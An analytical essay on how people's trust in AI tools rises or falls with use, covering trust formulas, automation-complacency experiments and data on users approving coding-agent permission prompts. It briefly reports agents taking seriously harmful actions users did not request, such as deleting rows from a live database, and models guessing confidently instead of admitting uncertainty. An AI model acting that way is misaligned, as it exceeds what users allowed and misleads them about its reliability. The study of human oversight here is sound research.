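By the end of the study, nearly everyone used AI every day, and the most common approach to a hard problem included ChatGPT. Respondents considered AI more reliable than at the start, but less safe with their data, which resembles the split between trust in ability and trust in access described earlier. Although they relied on AI more, they were not well calibrated. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, fewer than half answered correctly, and belief in the solutions exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

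This is only a partial counterexample, because people joined and left between rounds. There were 23 daily users in the second round and 22 in the third, while the number of less frequent users fell from 13 to one. The share of daily users could therefore have risen from 64% to 96% without anyone changing their habits, if nearly all the less frequent users dropped out. The researchers did not test for statistical significance. In a rough calculation that treats the first and last rounds as separate groups, the rise in perceived reliability is about twice its standard error, which is borderline, and the fall in data safety is about 1.7 times its standard error, which is weaker.

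### Where trust starts

Before chatbots were common, researchers thought that whether trust rose or fell over time depended on the kind of AI. In a 2020 review of experiments, Glikson and Woolley found that trust in robots tended to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual assistants and in AI embedded in other software often started high and fell. Many of the experiments measured how much people liked the AI or their general impression of it, which is not quite the same as trust.

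Trust in coding assistants did not start high in the recent studies, although one might expect trust in software to start high and then fall. The students in Shah and colleagues' study began almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, and the new users in Butler and colleagues' study began slightly below it when asked whether AI tools write correct code. Programmers may be warier than the participants in older experiments because they know how software fails, or because they have heard about AI's mistakes from colleagues. Half of the engineers in Butler and colleagues' first survey had never used an AI coding tool, yet most already had a neutral view of whether they could trust one.

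The skin-lesion experiment fits the older pattern better, since its participants were mostly unfamiliar with such systems and trusted this one fairly highly from the start. The ratings of data safety in Hümmer and colleagues' surveys also fit it better, since they began well above the midpoint and then fell. Perceived reliability in the same surveys began below the midpoint and rose, the pattern Glikson and Woolley associated with robots. Initial trust may depend as much on what people are trusting the AI to do as on whether it has a body.

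### How common falling trust is

The best available estimate of how often an individual's trust falls comes from a ten-day project in which 37% of students lost trust. Sampling error alone means the true share, even for similar students on a similar project, could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly a half. Vella and Blincoe's comments show that some people who use AI every day for months grow warier and others relax, but not how many do either.

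Most research on the subject is too short to settle the question or does not ask about trust. Vella and Blincoe found that many earlier studies had questioned developers only once or watched them for a single session. One bank surveyed its developers repeatedly, but for only six weeks. Other researchers followed developers for several months in randomised experiments, but counted completed tasks instead of asking the developers what they thought of the tools. Butler and colleagues ran the longest trial described here that repeatedly asked a fixed group of people the same question about trust. It lasted three weeks, and they suggested that future studies should run for six months to a year.

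Three weeks is about 15 working days, while someone who has used AI at work every day for a year has had roughly 250, probably with several different models. These studies also dealt mainly with assistants that suggest code or answer questions, whose mistakes a user can often see straight away. An agent that works alone for hours gives its user fewer chances to notice errors and may do more damage before anyone notices, so trust in agents could change differently.

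To measure that, researchers would need to question the same agent users every month or so, including those who quit, and record which model each person used and for what kind of work. They would also need to check a sample of the agents' output for errors to tell whether any fall in trust was warranted.

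## How failures and successes change trust

Trust in a tool can fall with use even if the tool never gets worse. Users may have expected too much at first, or they may give failures more weight than successes. They are also more likely to run into a rare but serious failure the longer they use the tool. A heavy user's lower trust may be accurate or too pessimistic, and an accurate view can become outdated when the developer releases a better version.

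### A simple formula for trust

The following formula is an illustration of how expectations and experience might combine:

trust = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Trust here is the share of tasks that a user expects the tool to get right. Before first using the tool, the user has expectations equivalent to having seen *a* successes and *b* failures. They then see *s* successes and *f* failures. An optimist with *a* = 19 and *b* = 1 starts with 95% trust, while a sceptic with *a* = *b* = 10 starts with 50%. Both hold their first opinion as firmly as if they had used the tool 20 times.

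Suppose the tool gets 85% of tasks right, so that 200 uses bring 170 successes and 30 failures:

| Uses | Optimist | Sceptic | Optimist who counts each failure three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 90% | 68% | 78% |
| 40 | 88% | 73% | 74% |
| 100 | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| 200 | 86% | 82% | 68% |

The optimist loses 9 points of trust and the sceptic gains 32, although both see the same results from the same tool. Neither has made a mistake, and both end up close to the true figure.

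More than half of the optimist's loss of trust comes in the first 20 uses. A failure on the first use would lower the optimist's trust by 4.5 points, but one more failure after 200 uses would lower it by only 0.4. If high hopes were the only reason for falling trust, most of the decline would come early, and heavy users' trust would then level off. A decline that continued for years would need another cause, such as harder tasks.

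The trust of the user in the last column ends up 17 points below the tool's true reliability, which is undertrust. More experience would not correct this, because this user's trust would eventually settle at about 65%. A sceptic who counted failures the same way would reach 64% after 200 uses, so the two users' initial levels of trust would hardly matter by then.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses a fuller version of this formula to predict how a person's trust in a robot changes from one task to the next. This version weights good and bad experiences separately and is fitted to each person, since some people are more forgiving than others.

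### Expecting too much

The best evidence that high expectations can cause a fall in trust comes from an older experiment on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the same system. One was correct, one left out the problems that drivers would meet, and one warned of extra problems that never occurred. Everyone drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

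Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that trust grew steadily among drivers with the correct description. It also grew among those who had read about problems that never occurred, though from a lower starting point. Among drivers with the idealised description, trust fell steadily and did not recover. All three groups used the same system, and drivers who knew about its failures in advance came to trust it more while experiencing them, so the failures alone cannot explain the fall.

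The formula above cannot fully account for this. It predicts that an optimist's trust will move closer to a sceptic's but never drop below it, as long as both hold their first opinions equally firmly and see the same results. According to the thesis, the idealised description raised trust only temporarily, and the more drivers had to revise their understanding of the system, the less they trusted it. The surprise itself may have reduced trust, perhaps because drivers began to wonder what else the description had left out.

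The thesis also describes a study on real roads, in which 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose quickly at first, levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving, and did not fall afterwards. This fits the formula's prediction that most of the change comes early, although ten drives is little experience compared with a year of daily use.

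Some users of language models also describe having had unrealistic expectations. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 49% said such errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. One of those who had lost trust recalled believing "almost naively" that ChatGPT would probably answer every question correctly. Others seem to have lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a false answer. The survey cannot show whether heavy users lost more trust, because the results do not separate the 36% who used language models daily from the rest.

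People can also rely heavily on a language model before it has earned any trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, discuss five of them with an adviser, and then answer again. In one of four experiments, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and both argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, 83% of people with an AI adviser adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those with a human adviser.

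A good record added little to this trust. After four conversations in which the AI had been right every time, 90% of people adopted its answer when it disagreed with them, not significantly more than the original 83%. But the AI was right more often in the first conversation than in the last, and in a slightly fairer comparison, a good record raised that share from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). A poor record had a larger effect in the first experiment, where the adviser was GPT-4.5. When it was right only half the time, the share fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth.

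Jones and colleagues measured reliance, which fell only when they told people the correct answers. They had instructed the AI to argue for wrong answers, so participants may have had good reason to expect better from it. The experiments therefore show how quickly reliance can fall from a high starting point, but not that people usually expect too much of AI.

High expectations probably explain less about programmers, because the students and engineers in the previous section started with fairly neutral views of coding assistants on average, though some may have had high hopes. What people see in advance also does not always affect their trust. In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues showed some participants examples of high-confidence predictions beforehand and others low-confidence ones, but the two groups did not differ in trust. However, these participants never learned which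 predictions were wrong, so they had no clear failures to be surprised by.

### Whether failures count for more

In many experiments, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. This asymmetry can occur without any bias, though researchers often call it negativity bias.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured people's trust in an automated aid after each use. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested their memory 40 times by asking which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, people chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and found out whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

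| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's first and final choices were the same, a failure by the aid moved trust about three times as far as a success. But someone who gives every result equal weight would show a similar difference. If a user expects a tool to succeed 80% of the time, a failure is further from what they expected than a success is, and in the formula it moves trust four times as far. The user's trust still stays level overall if the tool is right 80% of the time, because successes are four times as common. At 70% trust, the ratio is 2.3 to one.

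A better test of bias is where people's trust ended up. After 40 rounds, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80%, and 82 for the one at 90%. Participants had scored about 70 out of 100 on a questionnaire about their general trust in automation. If they started with the same trust in this aid, and held it as firmly as the users in the formula, unbiased updating would have brought them to about 70, 77 and 83. Only trust in the least reliable aid ended far below the unbiased figure, and the shortfall could be explained by participants counting each failure about twice.

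This calculation is rough because a person could rate their trust at 57 and still expect the aid to be right 70% of the time. But it suggests that any extra weight on failures is smaller than the factor of three in the earlier example. An optimist who counted each failure twice would still fall to 76%, nine points too low, after 200 uses of a tool that was 85% reliable.

Yang and colleagues found clearer bias in how people reacted to the outcome. When a person's first choice was right and the aid's advice was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and 3.7 if they did not, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Similarly, a programmer may lose more trust in an AI tool when its bug reaches customers than when they catch the bug before release.

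The aid also earned less trust by being right when the person already knew the answer. Based on the averages in the table, an aid would have to be right about 76% of the time to keep trust from falling in someone who always knew the answer and stuck to it, compared with 69% for someone who was always wrong without help and always followed the advice. A senior developer might therefore gain less trust in an assistant than a beginner would from seeing the same successes, because much of its work looks like something the senior developer could have done alone.

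Trust may instead rise when people feel less capable. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, trust rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale with each exchange, while people's confidence in their own abilities fell by about the same amount. The two trends may have separate causes, but people who doubt their own writing have more reason to credit the AI for a good paragraph.

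### Giving up on a better algorithm

A person can lose some trust in an algorithm and still be right to use it if the alternative is worse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that after people see an algorithm make mistakes, they often fail to compare it with the alternative.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do on their course. Some first saw how a statistical algorithm performed on 15 students, some made their own predictions and learned how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their pay on their own next ten predictions or on the algorithm's, earning a dollar for each prediction that was close enough.

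People who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, although choosing it would have earned them more on average ($1.78 compared with $1.38). Their confidence in it was about 2.5 or 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not seen it. Across the five studies, 83% of people who saw both sets of predictions saw the algorithm do better than the human, yet even they usually chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing a human's mistakes significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

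The fall in confidence was partly a correction. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. People who had seen no predictions expected the algorithm to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it actually got about six. Those who had seen its predictions expected 15 or 16, still far too many but much closer.

Watching the algorithm made people more realistic about how often it would be perfect but worse at estimating its average error, which was about four places. People who had seen no predictions guessed about five, while those who had seen both the algorithm's predictions and their own guessed 6.5.

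Perhaps people expect machines to be perfect and give up on them when they are not. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure this belief. It separates high expectations from all-or-none thinking, the idea that automation either works or does not. In the formula, a person with high expectations starts near 100%, while an all-or-none thinker gives a single failure enormous weight.

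Dietvorst and colleagues found that a desire for perfect predictions was not the main reason people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err. In every group they asked, people thought the algorithm was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. Even among those who expected the algorithm to be perfect more often than they would be themselves, seeing it err reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

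Later work found less difference in how people respond to human and machine failures. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe a pattern in which people trust AI less than human experts throughout. Trust in both changes in the same way, falling after a failure and slowly recovering as correct advice accumulates. On this account, because people trust AI less to begin with, they do not judge its mistakes more harshly than a human expert's.

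Jones and colleagues' experiment with human and AI advisers seems at first to support Dietvorst and colleagues. At the end, 90% of people adopted the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. A mixed record therefore reduced adoption by 35 percentage points for AI advisers but only six for human advisers.

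But the AI with a mixed record still persuaded slightly more people than even the human advisers who had always been right. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was human. Nearly everyone with the AI recognised it, but about half of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they adopted the adviser's answer. Human advisers persuaded only half of people even in the first conversation, so the AI may have lost more influence simply because it had more to lose.

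Trust in a tool may depend as much on which tasks it fails at as on how often it fails. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a predictive algorithm was less accurate when its errors came on tasks labelled "easy" than when they came on tasks labelled "difficult". This is a reasonable way to judge a person, since an accountant who cannot add is unlikely to be good at tax law. It is less reliable for AI, which can fail at a trivial task and still do well on much harder ones. A developer who sees an agent miscount the items in a list may wrongly conclude that it cannot find a subtle bug.

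### Rare failures

Some failures are so rare that most new users will never have seen one. If a serious failure, such as an agent deleting a database, occurs with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions:

| Sessions | Chance of having seen at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
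| 750 | 53% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Someone who runs three sessions a day, every working day, reaches 750 in about a year. Among 1,000 such users, about 530 will have seen a serious failure, compared with ten out of 1,000 people who have used the tool ten times. The heavy users might trust the tool less even if both groups started with the same expectations and reacted to failures in the same way.

Heavy users are usually better informed about the risk of serious failures. A user learns very little about that risk from ten good sessions. Even if a tool failed badly in a quarter of all sessions, about one user in 18 would get through ten without a problem. A user who has seen one serious failure in 750 sessions can estimate the risk at about one in 750, which is close to the true rate.

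The calculation assumes that users notice failures and that every session carries the same risk. The second assumption is unlikely to hold, because heavy users may give an agent longer jobs and more access, and so run into serious failures sooner. Light users can hear about failures from colleagues or the news, which would narrow the gap between the groups. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, an example of a false answer led one person to write that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

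It makes sense to give a failure more weight if it does more harm. If trust is simply the share of sessions that go well, one failure in 750 lowers an experienced user's trust by only about a tenth of a percentage point in the formula, however much harm it does. Suppose that an agent saves half an hour per session but once in 1,000 sessions causes damage that takes 100 hours to repair. The repairs average six minutes per session, so using the agent is still worthwhile. If the repair took 1,000 hours, the average would be an hour, and the agent would take more time than it saved even though 999 sessions out of 1,000 went well.

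Even then, the user could keep the agent but remove its access to live data, which might prevent most of the damage and still save most of the half hour.

### When distrust is accurate

Distrust is accurate when it matches how often the tool fails at the user's own tasks and how much harm those failures do. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents adjusted their trust to the stakes. One fully trusted ChatGPT's information when an error would not matter, but trusted it only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

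An early failure is more likely to cause an overreaction than a later one. A failure that occurs in one session in 1,000 will affect one user in 100 within their first ten sessions. Judging only from their own experience, those users would put the risk at one in ten, a hundred times too high. If they then stop using the tool, they won't get the evidence that would correct this estimate.

Excessive distrust can last longer than excessive trust, because people who trust a tool too little may stop using it and never see it succeed. People who trust it too much keep using it and have more chances to see it fail.

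### Outdated distrust

Distrust can also be accurate when it forms but wrong a few months later. AI companies often replace their models with better ones, and people may apply their low opinion of the old model to the new one. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first experiment but switched to GPT-5 for the fourth because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Anyone who had learned to distrust AI from using GPT-4.5 would by then have been judging a model they could no longer use.

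Heavy users may be especially slow to adjust because new results have more old experience to outweigh. Suppose a new version raises a tool's reliability from 85% to 95%. After 200 uses of the old version, the optimist in the first example trusts the tool at 86%. If they count old and new results equally, 50 uses of the new version raise their trust only to 88%. Another optimist, who had used the old version 20 times, would reach 93% after the same 50 uses. Even after 200 uses of the new version, the heavy user would be at 90%, still five points too low.

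Counting each failure three times makes the problem much worse. This user's estimate would have been 68% when they stopped using the old version, and would reach only 76% after 200 uses of the new one, which is 19 points too low.

Heavy users could avoid most of this by giving old results less weight after each upgrade. If the optimist counted each earlier result as a tenth of a new one, 50 uses of the new version would raise their trust to 92%. But users would have to know that the tool had changed and that the change affected their kind of work. A new version may be much better at web pages and no better at old databases, so discounting all earlier failures equally would be a mistake.

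People may also doubt that a machine can improve. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies thought humans were better than the algorithm at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That view was fair for a fixed statistical formula, but it applies less well to an AI product whose developer regularly replaces the underlying model, even if a particular version does not learn from a user's corrections as a colleague would.

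None of the experiments in this section followed users from an older AI model to a better one, so they offer only indirect evidence about outdated distrust. Rieger and colleagues describe trust recovering slowly, which suggests that it can come back, but only for people who keep using the system and see it give good advice.

Even heavy use may not show whether a rare failure has become less likely. Suppose an agent deletes a user's database and the developer then releases a version said to be ten times safer. To be reasonably sure that the risk is now below one in 1,000 per session, the user would need about 3,000 sessions without a serious failure. At three sessions per working day, that would take about four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the new version long before then. The user would therefore have to judge it mainly from the developer's tests and other people's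 experience.

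## When experience leads to complacency instead

A failure can lower a user's trust only if the user notices it. The calculations so far are mostly based on the assumption that users notice every failure. That is roughly true when an assistant's code either runs or crashes, but much less so when an agent returns 2,000 lines of working code that contain a security hole. When errors stay hidden, long experience can lead users to trust a tool more than they should and check its work less.

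### Hidden errors

Let *r* be the tool's true reliability, the share of tasks it gets right, and let *d* be error visibility, the probability that the user notices an error when the tool makes one. The user sees a failure only when both things happen, so:

experienced reliability = 1 − (1 − r)d

Like the trust formula above, this is an illustration that nobody has fitted to data. It also ignores correct work that a user mistakes for an error. For a tool that gets 85% of tasks right, it gives:

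| Error visibility | Experienced reliability | Unnoticed errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 12 |

The optimist in the earlier example noticed all 30 failures, and their trust fell from 95% to 86% after 200 uses. At a visibility of 0.9, it would have fallen to 87%. At 0.2, it would have risen to 97%, and the trust of the sceptic who started at 50% would have risen to 93%. Experience raises the optimist's trust if they notice less than a third of the tool's errors and lowers it if they notice more.

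Giving extra weight to failures does not solve the problem. At a visibility of 0.2, a user who counted each noticed failure three times would still settle at about 92%. They would have to count each one almost six times to reach the true 85%.

Jones and colleagues' experiments with AI advisers that gave wrong advice fit this account, since people relied less on a poor adviser only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without those answers, the adviser's errors were hard to see.

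A user who finds a tool 97% reliable cannot tell from that figure alone whether it is right 97% of the time and they notice every error, or it is right 85% of the time and they miss most of the errors. Willison stopped reading every line of his agents' code because the agents had become more reliable. He may well be right that they have, but the less code he reads, the less his own experience can confirm it.

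### How less checking hides more errors

How visible a tool's errors are depends partly on the user. Someone who checks less notices fewer errors, which makes the tool look better and seems to justify checking even less.

Suppose a user notices 90% of the errors in work they check and, because some errors cause trouble anyway, 10% of the errors in work they don't. They check everything in the first month. After that, they check 5% of each month's work for every error they noticed per 100 tasks the month before. The tool gets 85% of tasks right throughout.

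| Month | Share of work checked | Error visibility | Experienced reliability | Unnoticed errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.90 | 86.5% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.64 | 90.4% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 48% | 0.48 | 92.7% | 7.7 |
| 6 | 25% | 0.30 | 95.5% | 10.5 |
| 12 | 19% | 0.25 | 96.2% | 11.2 |

By the end of the year, the user checks less than a fifth of the work, and the tool appears to have improved by ten points. Checking levels off there only because some errors surface without it. If unchecked errors never surfaced, checking would fall towards zero under the same rule.

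The user mistakenly counts unchecked work as correct. Each month, from the first to the twelfth, they find errors in 13.5% of the tasks they check. A user who chose at random which tasks to check, and looked only at that figure, would see that nothing had changed.

Checking less can still be sensible. In this example, checking a task has a 12% chance of revealing an error that would otherwise stay hidden. If such an error would waste half an hour, a check saves 3.6 minutes on average, so a ten-minute check isn't worthwhile. If the error would waste ten hours, the same check saves 72 minutes on average.

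### Constant reliability and divided attention

Psychologists produced this kind of complacency in the laboratory long before modern AI tools existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

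For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. Some of them had a routine that was always poor, so consistency itself seems to have mattered, not only a good record. Perhaps the participants whose routine kept changing could never settle on how much attention it needed.

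The difference disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how the routine behaved. So they could see the failures, and missed them only when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. This suggests that heavy users won't necessarily learn to check properly by repeating the same work under the same conditions.

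Developers who use coding agents often divide their attention in a similar way. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had trouble measuring how long developers spent on tasks because some did unrelated work while they waited for an agent to finish. A developer running four agents has four automated tasks to monitor and probably some work of their own.

The comparison is limited because a malfunction in a flight simulator passes quickly, while code remains and can be reread the next day. The reliability of AI tools also varies a great deal from one task to another, and varying reliability helped people stay alert in the 1993 experiment. But it can keep users alert only if they notice it, and a developer who sees few of an agent's errors may think its work is equally good on every task.

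### Training that includes failures

If complacency comes from seeing too few failures, showing people some failures during training should help. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something went wrong and then diagnosed the fault. In training, some participants experienced faults for which the alarm did not sound, while others learned only that the aid might fail.

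People who had experienced the alarm failing to sound monitored it more carefully than those who had only heard about such failures, and they missed fewer faults when it failed again. But their distrust did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. They were no more careful about these and no less likely to act on a wrong one.

A related experiment from the same laboratory, also with 24 people, focused on the aid's diagnoses. The researchers measured complacency by how much information people looked up before accepting the aid's advice. Those who had experienced failures in training looked up significantly more. Complacent people were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, though not all did. The training did not remove the risk entirely.

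These experiments had only 24 participants each, so their estimates are imprecise, but the pattern they suggest matters for heavy users. A developer whose agent has broken tests several times will learn to run the tests, but may not learn to check whether the agent has copied customer data into a log file, because they have never noticed a failure of that kind. One person can therefore be wary and complacent about the same tool. In Lee and See's terms, their trust is highly specific, but it reflects only the failures they have seen.

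### Knowing more about AI

Knowledge of AI might protect people from complacency even if practice does not. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected that people who know nothing about AI would avoid it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on their knowledge of AI, their experience with AI or programming, and how much they had heard about AI.

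The probability that someone changed their answer after AI advice rose from 20% among people with no background to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. The rise is better supported than the fall. Horowitz and Kahn's fitted model peaks at a background score of about 0.42, but three quarters of the participants scored below roughly 0.31, so for most people in the sample a stronger background went with slightly more reliance. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. In the unadjusted data, the peak comes earlier, near the average score.

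Changing an answer is also different from making a mistake. If advice is right or wrong at random, someone who follows it more often will follow more good advice as well as more bad. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them had little accuracy to lose by switching. And in 2022, when the survey took place, a person could get a fairly high background score without ever having used an AI tool at work.

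In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did look at mistakes. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates after adjusting for other differences were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

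The two groups had almost identical scores on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 for cadets, 0.59 for the public), so general distrust does not explain why cadets made half as many of these mistakes. Cadets paid more attention to the evidence about their adviser. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when they read that testing was still going on. For the public, the two figures were nearly equal.

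Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may be responsible. Cadets scored higher than the public on AI background, but background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, and someone who can recognise an aircraft can recognise bad advice about it. But practice scores did not significantly predict mistakes either. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the public. The comparison therefore cannot show what made the cadets less prone to automation bias.

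Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make excessive distrust far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to count rounds in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

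### Clicking through permission prompts

The most direct evidence about people who supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

A 97% approval rate for commands does not show that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision, since users may send one back because they want a different feature, and plans are usually easier to read than shell commands. Still, the contrast between how users respond to commands and plans suggests that the same people pay attention when their opinion affects the result.

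Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still chose to see.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to learn whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

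Fatigue accounts for few of the failures, although the decline looks like fatigue. If everyone had been as alert as the testers who saw the command early, about 179 people would have caught it instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have approved it. Most testers were apparently not reading prompts closely even before repetition could tire them.

The decline may have other causes. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner, so the testers who saw the command late may have been more careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command would appear.

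The setting was also artificial, which could have made people either more or less careful. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. They might have assumed that nothing there could do much harm, and in fact nothing dangerous ever ran. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. A developer working on their company's live database might catch far more than 13.6%, or might be in a hurry and catch fewer.

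Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are not typical, so this does not show how often users let damaging actions through, but it does show that some do.

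The company had a commercial reason to publish these results, because evidence that human review works badly supports its decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check. It says the change lets its agent run for longer and that people who use the check produce about 25% more proposed code changes. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) nevertheless agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. He wanted more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

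Anthropic's interest is a good reason to doubt the exact figures, but the 1993 experiment gives independent grounds to expect poor monitoring in these conditions. Permission prompts interrupt other work and nearly always concern something harmless, and each approval that seems to do no harm makes the next one easier. Even a wrong approval often has no visible result, because the damaged file has a backup or nobody opens it for weeks.

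### Fluent errors

As AI tools improve, they make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Crude mistakes tend to disappear first, because they crash the program or look absurd. The remaining errors include code that passes its tests but does the wrong thing in an unusual case. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about military AI, whose errors are often plausible but false outputs.

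A more accurate tool can let more errors through if its errors are harder to notice. Suppose one tool gets 85% of tasks right and its user notices 90% of the errors, so 1.5 errors per 100 tasks go unnoticed. Its successor gets 95% right, but the user notices only 20% of the errors. Four errors per 100 tasks now go unnoticed, even though the new tool makes only a third as many errors overall. This example assumes that errors become harder to notice, but better models may also make them easier to notice by writing thorough tests or pointing out doubtful passages.

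Whether a model admits that it does not know an answer also matters. A refusal to answer is a failure that everyone notices, while a confident guess may pass for knowledge. Suppose that two models can each answer 80 questions out of 100. On the other 20, one model guesses 60% of the time and the other 5%, and both otherwise refuse to answer. Users notice one wrong answer in five:

| Out of 100 questions | Model that guesses 60% of the time | Model that guesses 5% of the time |
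|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Refusals | 8 | 19 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong answers that the user notices | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Experienced reliability | 90% | 81% |

The model that guesses more often gives 12 times as many wrong answers, but it appears more reliable to someone who counts a refusal as a failure. Such a user might switch to it after months of comparing the two models.

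AI errors are hardest to see when a user asks for help with something they could not do alone. In the last round of Hümmer and colleagues' surveys, people most often said they would use AI for difficult problems (74%, compared with 57% for simple ones). Fewer than half solved the hardest test problem, but about 69% of those who rated ChatGPT's solution to it thought they could prove the solution was right. The sample was tiny, and these figures may cover slightly different people. But if they are roughly right, some respondents who were confident they could check the answer had checked it badly or not at all.

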